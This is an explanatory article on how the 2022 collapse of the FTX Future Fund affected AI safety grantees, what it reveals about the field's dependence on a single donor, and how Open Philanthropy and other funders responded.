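# The 2022 FTX Future Fund collapse and what it shows about AI safety's dependence on funding

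## The Future Fund, its AI safety grants and the collapse

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came from the people behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange then worth $32 billion on paper. The fund opened in February and stopped work in November, when FTX ran out of money and went bankrupt. It made more grants in artificial intelligence than in any other area, and most of those grants supported AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, and others feared they would have to give back what they had received.

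The collapse raises the question of how much AI safety research had depended on this one donor. Without a given grant, the work it funded might never have happened, it might have happened later or on a smaller scale, or another funder might have paid for it at the same time. Which of these is true depends a good deal on what kind of grants these were.

### FTX and its foundation

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX and also owned Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to donate where their money will do the most good, and he said he had gone into finance to give the proceeds away. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that his fortune at one point exceeded $22 billion. The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, one of several organizations through which he gave.

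The FTX Future Fund announced its launch on 28 February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. All four worked at FTX or Alameda, so a failure there would hit every large donor at once.

Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, came from Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The other founding members of the Future Fund team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined by June. Five people could not closely examine hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of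 proposals, and their main aim for the first year was to test ways of making grants that did not require such close review.

### Three channels for grants

Anyone could apply to the open call, which ran for three weeks until 21 March. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and financed 69, about 4%. The staff had hoped to attract founders from outside their own circles, but most of the applications that interested them came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. The process took about twice as long as the staff had hoped, and they had no plans to repeat it soon.

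A regrant was a grant that an outside person recommended from a budget the fund had given them. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program* explained that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities, and people with local knowledge might. The fund began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The staff screened each recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, typically within 72 hours. The fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial. By mid-June the regrantors had used about $31 million of it, and over half of them had not yet made a grant.

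Staff-led grants were those that Beckstead's team found and chose themselves. They were few but large, and accounted for more than half of the money.

The FTX Future Fund published its first full accounts in June 2022:

| Channel | All grants and investments | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168, about $31 million | 60, $11 million |
| Open call | 69, about $26–27 million | 15, $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25, about $73 million | 1, $5 million |
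| Total | 262, about $132 million | 76, $20 million |

(The AI column adds up to $21 million because the fund rounded each figure.)

AI received more grants than any other area but ranked third in funding, behind effective altruism ($34 million) and biological risks ($30 million). Of the 76 AI grants, one was staff-led and the other 75 came through regrants and the open call, the two channels the fund had designed for projects its staff would not have found alone. Most of the AI grants were small. A $5 million regrant to the nonprofit Ought made up nearly half of the AI regrant money, and the other 59 AI regrants averaged roughly $100,000. Across all areas, 110 of the 168 regrants were for less than $50,000.

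The Future Fund's staff had expected the best staff-led grants to find money elsewhere if the Future Fund did not provide it, and by June they saw no reason to change their minds. But they thought most of the regrants had gone to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. This is only limited evidence that the regrants led to new work, because another funder could already have known about those projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate body, already made small grants to people learning to do AI safety research.

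The regranting trial was also due to end around October, after which the staff planned to review it. In June they guessed that it should continue in some form, but we can't assume that regrants would have continued at the same rate if FTX had survived.

### Why the totals differ

The fund kept making grants after June, and by 1 September it put its total awards at $160 million, Kahn reported. By one estimate based on its grants database, the fund awarded about $32 million for AI safety between February and August, compared with the $20 million for AI in the June accounts. The later cut-off probably explains much of the difference, but the two figures also reflect different judgements about which grants to count. Some grants in other categories also supported AI safety. For example, part of the $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure went to running LessWrong, a forum where many alignment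 researchers publish.

After the collapse, *The New York Times* counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, and *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* repeated the figure. This much larger total includes investments, above all FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of the size of the grants.

None of these figures shows how much money reached recipients. The Future Fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research website, but its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had turned the offer down after carrying out checks. According to a November 2022 news article preserved on Longterm Wiki, it was unclear how much of the $132 million the fund had distributed.

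### What the AI grants paid for

The fund's public lists of grants and regrants held 112 entries in late July 2022, each with a short description. These were the largest that dealt mainly with AI:

| Recipient | Amount | Channel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Regrant | Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Open call | Theory of AI alignment, with students and collaborators |
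| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Open call | Algorithms that help AI systems learn human values |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Open call | Risks of deception and persuasion by language models |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Regrant | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Regrant | Research and policy work on risks from AI |
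| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Open call | Models that point out flaws in other models' arguments |

The lists do not include the staff-led AI grant of about $5 million, which would rank alongside Ought's at the top. A $1 million regrant to the Federation of American Scientists covered both AI policy and high-skill immigration.

University researchers received the most money after Ought, about $4 million across seven grants, including the five in the table. The fund's support for universities went well beyond AI. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of press reports, at least 20 researchers at top universities received grants above $100,000 each, and university-linked projects received more than $13 million in all.

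Much of the rest went toward bringing people into the field. Besides ML Safety Scholars, the fund backed AI Safety Camp ($290,000), which runs research projects for newcomers, and AI Safety Support ($200,000), which coached aspiring researchers. It gave individuals grants, usually of $25,000 to $50,000, for a few months of research, and more than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, most of them on AI safety. Six prizes and competitions shared about $625,000. The fund also supported forecasting and communication, including $250,000 to rerun a well-known survey of when AI researchers expect machines to outperform people and $300,000 for a book by Brian Christian on human values and AI.

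Evaluation and interpretability, which have since become central to AI safety, hardly figure in the lists. Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where it could be dangerous. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a system's behaviour from its internal workings. Not one of the 112 descriptions uses either word for work on AI. Three grants come close to evaluation in substance:

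- Sergey Levine's $600,000 project on deception and persuasion.
- A $250,000 prize for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.
- A $50,000 competition to detect whether a neural network hides a "trojan", a change in behaviour that some unknown condition sets off.

The Future Fund grant closest to interpretability was probably for a $100,000 student competition on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

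The lists' 112 entries cover well under half of the grants that the fund had made by June, so they don't show that FTX money played almost no part in these two subfields. They leave out at least one important organisation, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was setting up one of the first teams to test language models for dangerous abilities. According to Longterm Wiki, the center disclosed after the collapse that it had received Future Fund money.

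### November 2022

The run on FTX began with a CoinDesk (2022) story on Wednesday 2 November about the balance sheet of Alameda, which had the same owner as FTX. The balance sheet showed that Alameda had invested heavily in FTT, a token that FTX issued. According to Blockworks' *FTX began to unravel one year ago today*, Alameda reported $14.6 billion in assets, including $3.66 billion of "unlocked" FTT and $2.16 billion of FTT collateral. If the token's price fell, Alameda would lose much of its wealth.

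On Sunday 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, said he was selling his remaining FTT. Within minutes Ellison, who ran Alameda, offered to buy his tokens at $22 each. The next morning Bankman-Fried said that FTX was "fine"; The Block's *FTX collapse timeline* logged the statement at 8:05. Customers kept leaving, and FTX did not have enough money to pay out the billions of dollars they tried to withdraw. It halted withdrawals (Zahn 2022, *A timeline of the historic collapse of FTX*).

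Zhao announced on Tuesday 8 November that Binance planned to acquire FTX. Binance withdrew the next day after examining FTX's finances, and by then two US regulators had begun to investigate whether FTX had mishandled customers' funds, according to Blockworks' *FTX Bankrupt, Hacked, Investigated*.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had financed them. They expected there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported the resignation as Thursday's news by eight o'clock on Friday morning. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants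 (updated)* (2022) also dated it to Thursday, although some accounts, including those of Kahn and ABI, give Friday.

On Friday 11 November, nine days after the CoinDesk story, FTX filed for bankruptcy along with more than 130 related companies, including Alameda. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

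### Three kinds of loss

How the bankruptcy affected a grantee depended mostly on where the money was on the day the fund stopped.

Some grantees had not yet received the money they were promised. The staff who processed payments had left, and the companies behind the fund now owed their remaining assets to customers and other creditors. Multi-year grants were especially at risk. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. Kahn reported that it received the first instalment in February 2022 and later learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Unlike ProPublica, a researcher who had left a job because of a Future Fund grant might have had no other resources.

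Other grantees had received their money but did not feel free to spend it. The FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under new management) might ask for it back, and it might have belonged to FTX's customers. Grantees who set the money aside for either reason had to find other funding or cut back the work, much as if they had never been paid. They might still be able to use the money later if the estate made no claim or agreed to a settlement.

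Grantees who had already spent their money faced a possible clawback, a legal demand from a bankrupt estate for the return of payments made before the bankruptcy. Their research might be finished and their staff paid, but any repayment would have to come out of what other donors had given for other purposes. Nover, in *Hard Numbers*, reported during Bankman-Fried's trial that the estate was trying to claw back as much as it could, including a gift of $6.5 million.

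The same grantee could be in all three positions. Suppose the fund had listed a single grant of $300,000 to a small organisation, to be paid in three equal parts, and that by November the organisation had spent the first payment, banked the second and was waiting for the third. It would certainly lose the third payment, would probably freeze the second, and might one day have to find another $100,000 to repay the first.

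## What a natural experiment requires and how far the collapse meets it

The ideal way to find out how much AI safety work depended on the Future Fund would be to cancel a random half of a large number of its grants and see what happened to the projects. The collapse looks a little like an accidental version of that trial, because many grantees suddenly lost their money through no fault of their own.

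*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside a researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure to some change. The change can be the withdrawal of something as well as its introduction. One of the paper's examples is the minimum price for alcohol that the Scottish government introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland before and after the policy with trends in England, which had no similar policy.

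To credit the policy with a fall in Scottish deaths, we have to assume that Scotland's reason for adopting it was not that deaths were already falling. We also have to assume that England is a fair stand-in for Scotland without the policy, and that nothing else happened in Scotland at the same time that could have produced a similar effect or cancelled it, such as a big new treatment programme.

Craig and colleagues do not require exposure to be as good as random, which they treat as one end of a spectrum, but they warn that selective exposure is always a concern. The FTX collapse meets the condition about the cause fairly well, but it meets the conditions about the comparison group and compensating changes much less well.

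### The cause of the loss

FTX failed because of what its executives did with customers' money, and no grantee's research could have caused or prevented that. When Beckstead and colleagues resigned, they expressed no doubts about the work they had funded. In this respect, the collapse is a better natural experiment than most funding losses. Funders usually drop a project because they have lost confidence in it, and if the project then folds, we can't tell whether it folded because it lacked money or because of the weakness the funders had noticed.

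But the grantees were not a random sample of AI safety projects. At least one grantmaker had already found each of them convincing, so other funders were probably more likely to as well. Grantees also had some control over how exposed they were to FTX. In a comment under the resignation letter, a member of Lightcone's staff wrote that the organisation had taken a Future Fund grant despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty, but had gone to a different funder for a property loan, partly to avoid a longer entanglement with FTX. More cautious organisations may have lost less and may also have been better at surviving a loss.

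The losses also did not fall at random among the grantees. A student with a stipend for the summer of 2022 had probably received all of it by November, while an organisation with a three-year grant could lose most of it. So the projects that lost the most money were probably larger and longer than the ones that lost nothing, and they would have differed in other ways even if FTX had survived.

### The comparison group

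The fund thought the projects it rejected were worse than those it financed, so applicants who narrowly missed out would be a better comparison group for grantees than rejected applicants as a whole. A commenter on the FTX Future Fund's June 2022 accounts suggested comparing projects just above and just below the line for funding, a method called regression discontinuity. First reviewers rated about 20% of the 1,700 open-call applications at six out of ten or higher, and the fund financed only 18% of those, which left roughly 280 well-rated applications without a grant to draw on. The fund had also assigned places in its regranting programme partly at random, and the same commenter pointed out that researchers could use this to study how different grantmakers affect results. Outsiders can't carry out either study, because the fund published neither the scores nor the regrantors' names. Both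 studies would also measure the effect of receiving a grant, which may differ from the effect of losing one halfway through.

Projects with other funders are a poor comparison because the collapse affected them too. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* recommends control groups that are independent of the event and unaffected by its spill-over. Open Philanthropy responded to the likely loss of the FTX Future Fund by pausing most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth. It said it would have to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value for money at which it would still make a grant, partly because FTX's grantees would now compete for the same money. In January 2023 it reported that only about 40% to 70% of its grantmaking in these areas over the previous 18 months, by dollar value, would have cleared the new bar. So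 a project that FTX had never funded could still lose funding because of the collapse. If we compared it with a former FTX grantee and found that both had struggled, we might wrongly conclude that the loss of FTX money had made no difference.

A simple comparison of AI safety before and after November 2022 would also reflect other changes. Open Philanthropy had become poorer over the preceding year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy.

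The best comparison is probably between the fund's grantees who had received all their money by November and those who were still waiting for some of it, since the fund had approved both groups. The comparison would have to allow for the size and length of the grants, and the collapse affected even the fully paid grantees, who had to worry about clawbacks.

### Other funders stepped in

The collapse falls furthest short on the requirement that nothing else change to offset the loss. Within a week of the resignations, Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX Future Fund grantees whose money had not arrived, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for creditors or depositors. Other funders made smaller offers. Many of the projects that lost FTX money were therefore not without money for long, and we can observe only the effect of losing FTX money and then looking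 for help.

Social policy trials face the same problem. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, examined a trial of classroom job training in which people who were not given a place could find similar training elsewhere. Similar results in both groups could mean that training does nothing or that almost everybody got trained. Heckman and colleagues concluded that a programme's failure to outperform close substitutes is no evidence that the kind of service it provides is ineffective.

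If a grantee lost FTX money but carried on with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the project's survival shows that it did not depend on one particular funder. It does not show whether the project could have continued without funding. This distinction matters for AI safety because a field can withstand the loss of any one donor as long as another is willing to pay, and still be unable to continue if both withdraw.

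Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found a related pattern in Head Start, an American public preschool programme. About a third of the children who attended because they had won a place by lottery would otherwise have gone to another preschool. The programme did more for children who would otherwise not have attended preschool at all. The average effect across all FTX grantees could likewise hide a large effect on the few who had no other source of funding.

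### Driven, accelerated and substitutable work

The three possible answers to how much a project owed to its grant lead to different expectations about what happens when the money stops:

| Kind of work | Without the grant | After the money stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driven | It would not have happened | It ends unless someone replaces the money |
| Accelerated | It would have happened later or on a smaller scale | It continues, but more slowly or with fewer people |
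| Substitutable | Another funder would have paid for it at the same time | Another funder takes over and little changes |

Evaluators of public spending make similar distinctions, using "deadweight" for the share of a programme's results that would have happened anyway. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009) drew on more than 280 evaluations of British economic development and regeneration projects, and put average deadweight at around 40%. Individual estimates ranged from zero to 98%, so the average can't be used to predict deadweight for a particular grant. SfTI, a New Zealand research programme, counts larger scale and earlier results among the possible effects of funding, which corresponds to accelerated work.

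Funding can have different effects within a single project. The first salary might make the work possible, while the third might only speed it up. When Open Philanthropy ranked past grants to set its new funding bar, it sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million might do much more good than the next.

When one funder's money can replace another's, a grant can also affect organisations that didn't receive it. The Lightcone commenter said they had preferred FTX's money to Open Philanthropy's partly because taking it would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere. If so, some of the work that depended on Lightcone's FTX grant was at organisations that never dealt with FTX, and a study that followed only FTX's grantees would miss it.

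Starting a project is also different from keeping it going. In one example from the fund's June accounts, a regrantor came across a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, and recommended a $175,000 grant for him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach took it instead of a pending offer from a law firm. By the fund's account, he did that work because of the grant. But once someone like Leach has spent several months in a field, other funders can see what he has done, and one of them might well pay for the next year. After a collapse, the original funding would then look replaceable, even though no other funder would have paid to start the work.

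The opposite mistake is also possible. Open Philanthropy might have been willing to fund a project in spring 2022 but rejected it in early 2023 because it had raised its bar for grants. If the project then closed, it would seem to have existed only because of FTX, even though another funder would have paid for it at the time. What happened after November 2022 is therefore better evidence of whether projects needed money to continue than of whether FTX's money had caused them to exist.

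### An invented example

Replacement funding can hide much of the effect of losing a grant. Suppose 20 projects each lose a grant. Other funders replace the money for 12 of them, and all 12 are still running a year later. The other eight get no replacement money, and four of them are still running. The overall survival rate is 80%, which makes it look as if the lost grants hardly mattered.

But the 12 rescued projects had money all along, so we never saw what they would have done without it. If all 12 would have closed, then only the other four would have survived, which is 20%. If all 12 would have kept going, the figure is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The observations fit anything in between. If *u* is the unknown share of the rescued projects that would have survived unaided, the survival rate of all 20 without money is

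0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × *u*

where 0.4 is the share of projects left without money, 0.5 is their survival rate and 0.6 is the share rescued. The unknown *u* can be anything from 0 to 1.

The naive figure of 80% is the top of the range and is correct only if the replacement money saved no projects. The range is 60 percentage points wide, which equals the share of projects rescued, so the more projects other funders rescue, the less we learn about what would have happened without them.

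Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds. Robins and Manski derived them independently in 1989 and 1990, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015). *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) gives the formula for a yes-or-no outcome such as survival. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that these bounds are often of little practical interest because they include the possibility of no effect. Here, even if we assume that money never harms a project, funding all 20 projects instead of none could have raised their survival rate by anything from zero to 80 percentage points.

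To get a narrower answer we have to assume something about the rescued projects. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range, which for the invented example gives:

| Assumption about the 12 rescued projects | Survival of all 20 without money |
|---|---|
| None | 20% to 80% |
| At least as likely as the other eight to survive unaided | 50% to 80% |
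| Exactly as likely | 50% |
| At most as likely | 20% to 50% |

Which row applies depends on how funders chose which projects to rescue, and their criteria differed after the FTX collapse. Open Philanthropy judged FTX grantees by the same standard of cost-effectiveness as other applicants and expected to refuse some, possibly a sizeable fraction. That standard seems to favour stronger projects, but Open Philanthropy also gave priority to urgent cases, and these could include strong projects. A talented newcomer with no savings, for example, might merit a grant but have to quit within a month without one. Nonlinear, a small organisation, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 to grantees in an "existential financial crisis", who were presumably among the least able to continue without help. Because funders selected on both merit and need, we don't know whether the rescued projects were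 sturdier or more fragile than the rest.

Open Philanthropy's ranking of past grants included some made by FTX's funders. A researcher could use that ranking to compare FTX grantees just above the new funding bar with those just below it, but Open Philanthropy gave little public detail about where the bar was.

The calculation also assumes that replacement grants all served the same purpose and that each affected only the project receiving it. Neither assumption holds very well here. The grants came out of limited budgets, so rescuing one project could leave another without help. They also served different purposes. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for career transitions by individual Future Fund grantees, which may have supported people while their original projects ended. Counting all of those grants as rescued projects would overstate how much of the work survived.

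### A prediction about grant channels

In June 2022, the Future Fund's staff judged that the best staff-led grants would "largely get funded anyway" but that they themselves would have missed most of the regrants. If they were right, regrants should have been harder to replace after the collapse. Among grantees still owed money in November, those with regrants should have recovered a smaller share of it from other funders than those with staff-led grants.

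The Future Fund's staff wrote this five months before anyone knew which grantees would need replacement funding, so hindsight can't have shaped it. They also thought the regrants were about as good as their other grants. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantors' judgement any special weight. So if other funders did replace fewer regrants, lower quality would not be the obvious explanation.

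The AI grants alone can't settle the question, because only one of them was staff-led as of June. A test would have to include biosecurity and the fund's other areas, or compare the AI regrants with the 15 AI grants from the open call. It is less clear what to predict for the open call. It drew mostly on circles the staff already knew, but the staff singled out Lionel Levine's alignment project as one they might not otherwise have considered.

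Grant size also complicates the comparison. Most regrants were for less than $50,000, while 16 of the 25 staff-led grants and investments were for at least $500,000. Small grants are easier to replace, and Open Philanthropy said that they were especially likely to go ahead during its pause. But many small regrants went to individuals, who had fewer other funders to apply to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, could pay only charities and projects hosted by charities, according to a reply under *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*. A fair test would compare grants of similar size to similar kinds of recipient, and exclude those that the Future Fund had already paid in full.

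Even if other funders replaced regrants as readily as staff-led grants, the regrants could still have started work that nobody else would have started. By November the fund had published many of its regrants, and Open Philanthropy was asking grantees to come forward, so it mattered less that a project had once been hard to find. If funders were clearly less likely to replace regrants than staff-led grants of similar size, that would be better evidence that the fund had been reaching people whom other funders missed.

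## Funding records: how much was lost and who replaced it

The Future Fund supplied roughly a quarter of the money that the main philanthropic funders awarded to AI safety in 2022. Other funders replaced some of it, but none published enough to show how much. We know more about how Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund became more selective.

### The fund's share of AI safety funding

One estimate of AI safety grants in 2022, based mainly on the funders' own grant databases, gives these figures:

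| Funder | AI safety grants, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $73 million |
| Future Fund (February to August) | about $32 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $7 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $5 million |
| Total | about $117 million |

The Future Fund's share was 32/117, or about 27%. In its first year, it was the second-largest funder on the list and awarded more than four times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn.

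The share depends a good deal on what we count:

| Calculation | Future Fund | All funding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $32 million | $117 million | 27% |
| With the $20 million for AI in the fund's June accounts | $20 million | $105 million | 19% |
| With companies, universities and individual donors added | $32 million | $152 million | 21% |
| If the fund had kept up its pace until December | $64 million | $149 million | 43% |

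The third row adds about $35 million a year, nearly all of it the estimated cost of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture. That estimate is rough, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The last row assumes the fund would have awarded as much from August to December as it had from March to July. It probably would have awarded less, because the open call was a one-off and the regranting trial was due to end around October. But the other funders' figures cover a full year and the Future Fund's covers about five months, so 27% probably understates the fund's importance while it was operating.

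The estimate counts grants in the year a funder awards them, even if the money is for several years, so Open Philanthropy's totals vary widely from year to year. The 2021 total, for example, includes an $11 million grant to a research centre that would spend it over five years. The estimate may also count some money twice, because the Future Fund granted $3.9 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which passes its money on to others. If the $32 million includes all of that grant, removing it lowers the share to about 25%.

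The estimate's most important omission is the Future Fund's last three months of grants, those made after 1 August, which were excluded because the bankruptcy put many of them at risk of being returned. These grants were also the least likely to have been paid by November. The $32 million is therefore a poor measure of what grantees lost, though it is a reasonable measure of how big a funder the Future Fund was.

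### Money lost and money expected

No public total exists for the money that grantees were still owed or did not feel free to spend. Open Philanthropy probably came closest to having a total, because it asked affected grantees on its application form how much the Future Fund had promised them and how much of that was still unpaid.

The much larger figures cited for the collapse refer to money that people had expected in later years. Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with expectations before the collapse. Their estimate covers everything the fund might have supported, and only about 15% of the fund's money had gone to AI by June. If the fund had grown to $300 million a year and kept that share, AI would have received about $45 million a year. At $1 billion a year, the most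 the fund thought it could deploy, AI would have received about $150 million.

These sums do not belong in the total of unpaid grants, because the fund had not promised them to anyone and they depended on a fortune that turned out to be largely fictitious. But expecting money can change what people do before any of it arrives. A researcher might leave a job for a six-month grant because a second one seems likely, and other funders can give more generously if they think a wealthy newcomer will fund whatever they don't. A project started because of such expectations could suffer from the collapse even if the Future Fund had paid its grant in full.

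### Open Philanthropy's pause and its call for applications

Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX. Within days of the run on the exchange, it announced a pause on most new "longtermist" grants (those in AI risk, biosecurity and community growth). At that point it still described the loss of the FTX Foundation as a possibility. It did not yet know how far it would have to raise its bar for grants, and warned that the change could mean less support "for a lot of projects, or for relatively few".

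During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still honour its existing commitments and pay for whatever its core grantees needed to avoid costly disruption. It would also make urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed highly likely to clear the new bar. It asked many other applicants to wait about a month and expected to fund many of them within three months. Projects that already had a relationship with Open Philanthropy were therefore better protected than those that had relied on FTX alone.

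Commenters disagreed about whether raising the bar was the right reaction. One argued that Open Philanthropy should spend considerably more over the following year, since it made little sense to let good projects close if new donors were likely to appear later. Another replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove that a project was good, that new donors might take years to arrive, and that weaker projects should get about three months of money to wind down. A third suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, since they had already done much of the evaluation. Open Philanthropy reportedly took advice from the former staff.

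On 16 November, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy opened its call for affected grantees. The call was open to grantees who had not been paid, those who wanted to set their money aside, and anyone whose funding had been disrupted in some other way, such as people counting on a grant from an organisation that was itself waiting for FTX money. Applicants did not need to be close to running out of cash. They filled in a short form and provided their old Future Fund application instead of writing a new one.

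In its call, Open Philanthropy used the same cost-effectiveness standard as in its other programmes but promised to consider the benefits of stability and continuity, which gave affected projects some advantage over new ones of equal merit. It did not offer to insure grantees against clawbacks, which one commenter had suggested as a cheaper way to let them keep spending money they already had.

Open Philanthropy has not published the total number of grantees the programme funded or the total amount they received. A commenter asked for these figures five months later, and the thread contains no answer. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) lists the programme among the year's highlights but gives no amount. The only published sum is the $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, and Open Philanthropy recorded the programme's grants to organisations on other pages. That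 sum would cover 15 to 30 people at $25,000 to $50,000 each, the usual range for the Future Fund's research grants to individuals. It equals about 2% of the Future Fund's estimated AI safety awards, and some of it may have gone to people in other fields.

### The new funding bar

By about the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had given its staff new guidance, and its pause on most new longtermist funding commitments no longer applied. Its *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* explained in January 2023 how it had arrived at the new funding bar.

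The head of each team first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants the team had made in the previous 18 months. If Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose was supposed to rank higher. The rankings relied on rough estimates of impact and the grantmakers' intuitions. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, then merged the lists.

Next came the budget. Open Philanthropy worked out how much it could spend each year if it wanted its longtermist capital to last between 20 and 50 years. If capital earns a real return *r* and has to last *n* years, the share of the original sum that can be spent each year is

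*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

At a 5% return, spending the capital down over 20 years would use about 8% of the initial amount each year, and over 50 years about 5.5%, so the budget was not very sensitive to the horizon. It was more sensitive to how much of Open Philanthropy's total capital would go to longtermist work. That share had been about 30% in the past, and the exercise assumed 30% to 50%.

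Finally, Karnofsky divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and compared what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. He and his colleagues decided to fund everything in tiers 1 to 4, and to fund tier 5 grants only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate and did not commit them to long-term support.

By dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past grantmaking fell in tier 4 or better and about 70% in tier 5 or better, which is where the range comes from. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed.

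Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because more good projects now had no other funder. These percentages therefore do not represent a 30% to 60% cut in spending. Open Philanthropy expected to spread the money over a larger pool of applicants. Karnofsky told a commenter that he expected more discontinued grants than usual, although Open Philanthropy would generally give organisations time to plan.

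The percentages are also shares of dollars, not of projects, so a few large grants can dominate them. They exclude FTX's grants, some of which Open Philanthropy had ranked but left out to make the published figures easier to interpret. If FTX's AI safety grants had been exactly as good as Open Philanthropy's, between $13 million and $22 million of the $32 million would have cleared the bar. But the Future Fund had deliberately tried methods that involved less scrutiny, so its grants might have included both more failures and more good projects that Open Philanthropy had overlooked.

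Several commenters asked for the full ranking, and staff of a few organisations, including Lightcone, said they were happy for their own tiers to be public. Others objected that readers would judge a whole organisation by the tier of one grant. A published list that included the FTX grants would be about the best evidence available of which ones another large funder considered worth replacing.

### How Meta's share price blurs the picture

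Only part of the rise in the bar was due to FTX. Much of Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook, now Meta, and Open Philanthropy gave the fall in Meta's shares as one reason for raising the bar. Karnofsky added that Meta stock was a smaller part of the donors' portfolio than some people seemed to assume, but according to Berger, Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022.

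The decline affected grants well before November. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. It changed its plans midway through the year and gave $350 million. FTX had little to do with global health, so this cut is good evidence that Open Philanthropy would have become more selective in some areas even if FTX had survived. A third reason for the higher bar was the growing number of people seeking money for longtermist work.

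Open Philanthropy never said how much of the rise came from each cause, and separating them would be hard even with its internal records, because each loss made the other worse. If Meta's shares had fallen but FTX had survived, the Future Fund could have picked up some of the projects that Open Philanthropy dropped. Open Philanthropy would likewise have had more money to rescue the Future Fund's grantees if Meta's shares had not fallen.

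Open Philanthropy could have paid for all of the Future Fund's AI safety grants despite the fall in its assets. It recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its areas in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, and the Future Fund's $32 million for AI safety is about 5% of the 2022 total. Its new longtermist budget also left room for spending to roughly double before it would use up the capital in about 20 years. Open Philanthropy declined to promise to replace all the grants because it thought some of the money would do more good elsewhere or later.

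Staff time was another limit. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, said that all its AI teams were quite understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible application. Skoglund and Jona reported that she was then the only grantmaker who worked mainly on technical AI safety.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Many of the Future Fund's smaller grantees could naturally turn to the Long-Term Future Fund. Its median grant was about $23,000, compared with $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. But it was itself an FTX grantee, and about 45% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

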